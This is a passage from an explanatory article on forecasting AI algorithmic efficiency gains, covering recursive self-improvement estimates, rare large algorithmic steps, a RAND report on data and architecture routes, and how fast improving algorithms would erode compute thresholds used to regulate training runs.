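With equal weights, the pooled return would be 0.92, and the condition would fail. Progress accelerates indefinitely in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which vary all the inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Learning the true efficiency rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

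The lowest estimate arguably deserves more weight because the scenario holds compute fixed, so gains that appear only as compute grows should not count. Tadepalli favours the estimate based on running costs because those costs determine how many AI researchers a company can run at once. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that running costs fell mainly because developers distilled ever-larger models into small ones. That source of savings would also weaken if developers could no longer train larger models.

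### Smooth trends and rare steps

The main calculations in these models use steady rates, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also allows for temporary spurts. If progress comes in rare steps instead, an average rate that is correct over a century can be useless for forecasting the next five years. For example, algorithms that double in efficiency every year have the same long-run average growth, on a logarithmic scale, as algorithms with a 10% chance each year of improving about 1,000-fold and no progress otherwise. The table compares five-year forecasts for these cases and adds one in which nobody finds anything new but the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM keeps growing with compute.

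| Assumption | Compute grows 4.1-fold a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 32-fold | 32-fold |
| Rare 1,000-fold steps | 59% chance of no gain, 33% of 1,000-fold, 8% of a million-fold or more | The same, if finding a step needs no extra compute |
| A past step that grows with compute | 11-fold over an LSTM | No further gain |

If improvements come in rare steps, no possible outcome matches the 32-fold forecast. The most likely outcome is no gain, and a few years without gains would be weak evidence that progress had ended. Developers who already use Transformers get the 11-fold gain in the last row by training larger ones, so a forecaster who has already predicted the effect of more compute on Transformers would count that gain twice by adding it.

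AI training seems to have improved through a mixture of small, steady gains and rare large ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. As a check, it considers nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. The post suggests that this reduction might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data.

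Excluding hardware, that is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. A forecaster who accepts these rough numbers might therefore expect small improvements to give a gain of about 27-fold over the five years to the end of 2031, with a 6–8% chance of an additional step of at least tenfold. A steady 3-fold a year would give 243-fold over the same period. The lower forecast rests partly on one small model, and engineering gains have a ceiling, but it separates the trend in small improvements from the chance of a large step.

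### Where the next large step might come from

*Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, drew on how algorithms had improved in numerical analysis, operations research and computer science to identify two promising routes to likely large gains. One is better training data, which developers could get by generating synthetic data or removing less useful material. The other is an algorithm that learns more from the same data, either because it needs less computation than a Transformer or learns more from each training step.

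Price and colleagues consider three cases. If developers run out of data, small, specialised systems could dominate the market. If they find more data but no algorithm that uses it efficiently, work on large models could continue, but small ones would probably still dominate. If they find both, ever-larger models are likely to remain important in the near term.

To turn these cases into a forecast, someone has to supply probabilities. If each route had a 30% chance of success within five years and the two were independent, the chance that both succeed would be 9%. If success on one route doubled the chance on the other to 60%, the chance of both would be 18%. This could happen if, for example, a new architecture made better use of synthetic data. The forecaster should also assign some probability to routes that are not on the list. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less training compute for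 GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on later-stage training of a smaller model. That stage includes reasoning training, which doesn't fit neatly into either route.

### Planning a computation threshold

Some proposed rules for AI apply only to training runs above a certain amount of compute, since large clusters of chips are easier to find and monitor than small ones. Barnett considers an international agreement that would prohibit such runs. Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold because developers could train a dangerous model with a permitted amount of compute, and eventually on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

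Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. The next table shows how long it would take before 100 GPUs could do what 100,000 of the same GPUs do now, in the same time. The slowest rate comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which estimates the gain from algorithms when data and model size stay fixed.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
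|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 14.7 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years |

A regulator should therefore plan to lower the threshold regularly, basing each change on new measurements rather than a fixed schedule. With yearly reviews and a 3-fold trend, the threshold has to be at least three times lower than the compute needed for a dangerous model today. To also allow for one sudden tenfold gain between reviews, it has to be 30 times lower. A threshold that low will also cover many harmless models. A regulator who considers that too broad could choose a smaller margin and hold an emergency review whenever researchers confirm a large gain.

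Those measurements should come from training runs close to the threshold. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes methods that work at any scale, such as layer normalization, from those whose benefit depends on compute. A method that works at any scale weakens the threshold immediately, and researchers can't take it back once they have published it. If a method helps only far above the threshold, it makes permitted large runs more capable but does not make small runs more dangerous.

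Barnett argues that a lasting restriction would also have to cover some research on algorithms. Such a rule could focus on human researchers while they do most of the research, but would be much harder to enforce if AI systems could do it. A training threshold also misses gains from letting a finished model reason for longer. If those gains were enough to make a permitted model dangerous, the regulator would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.
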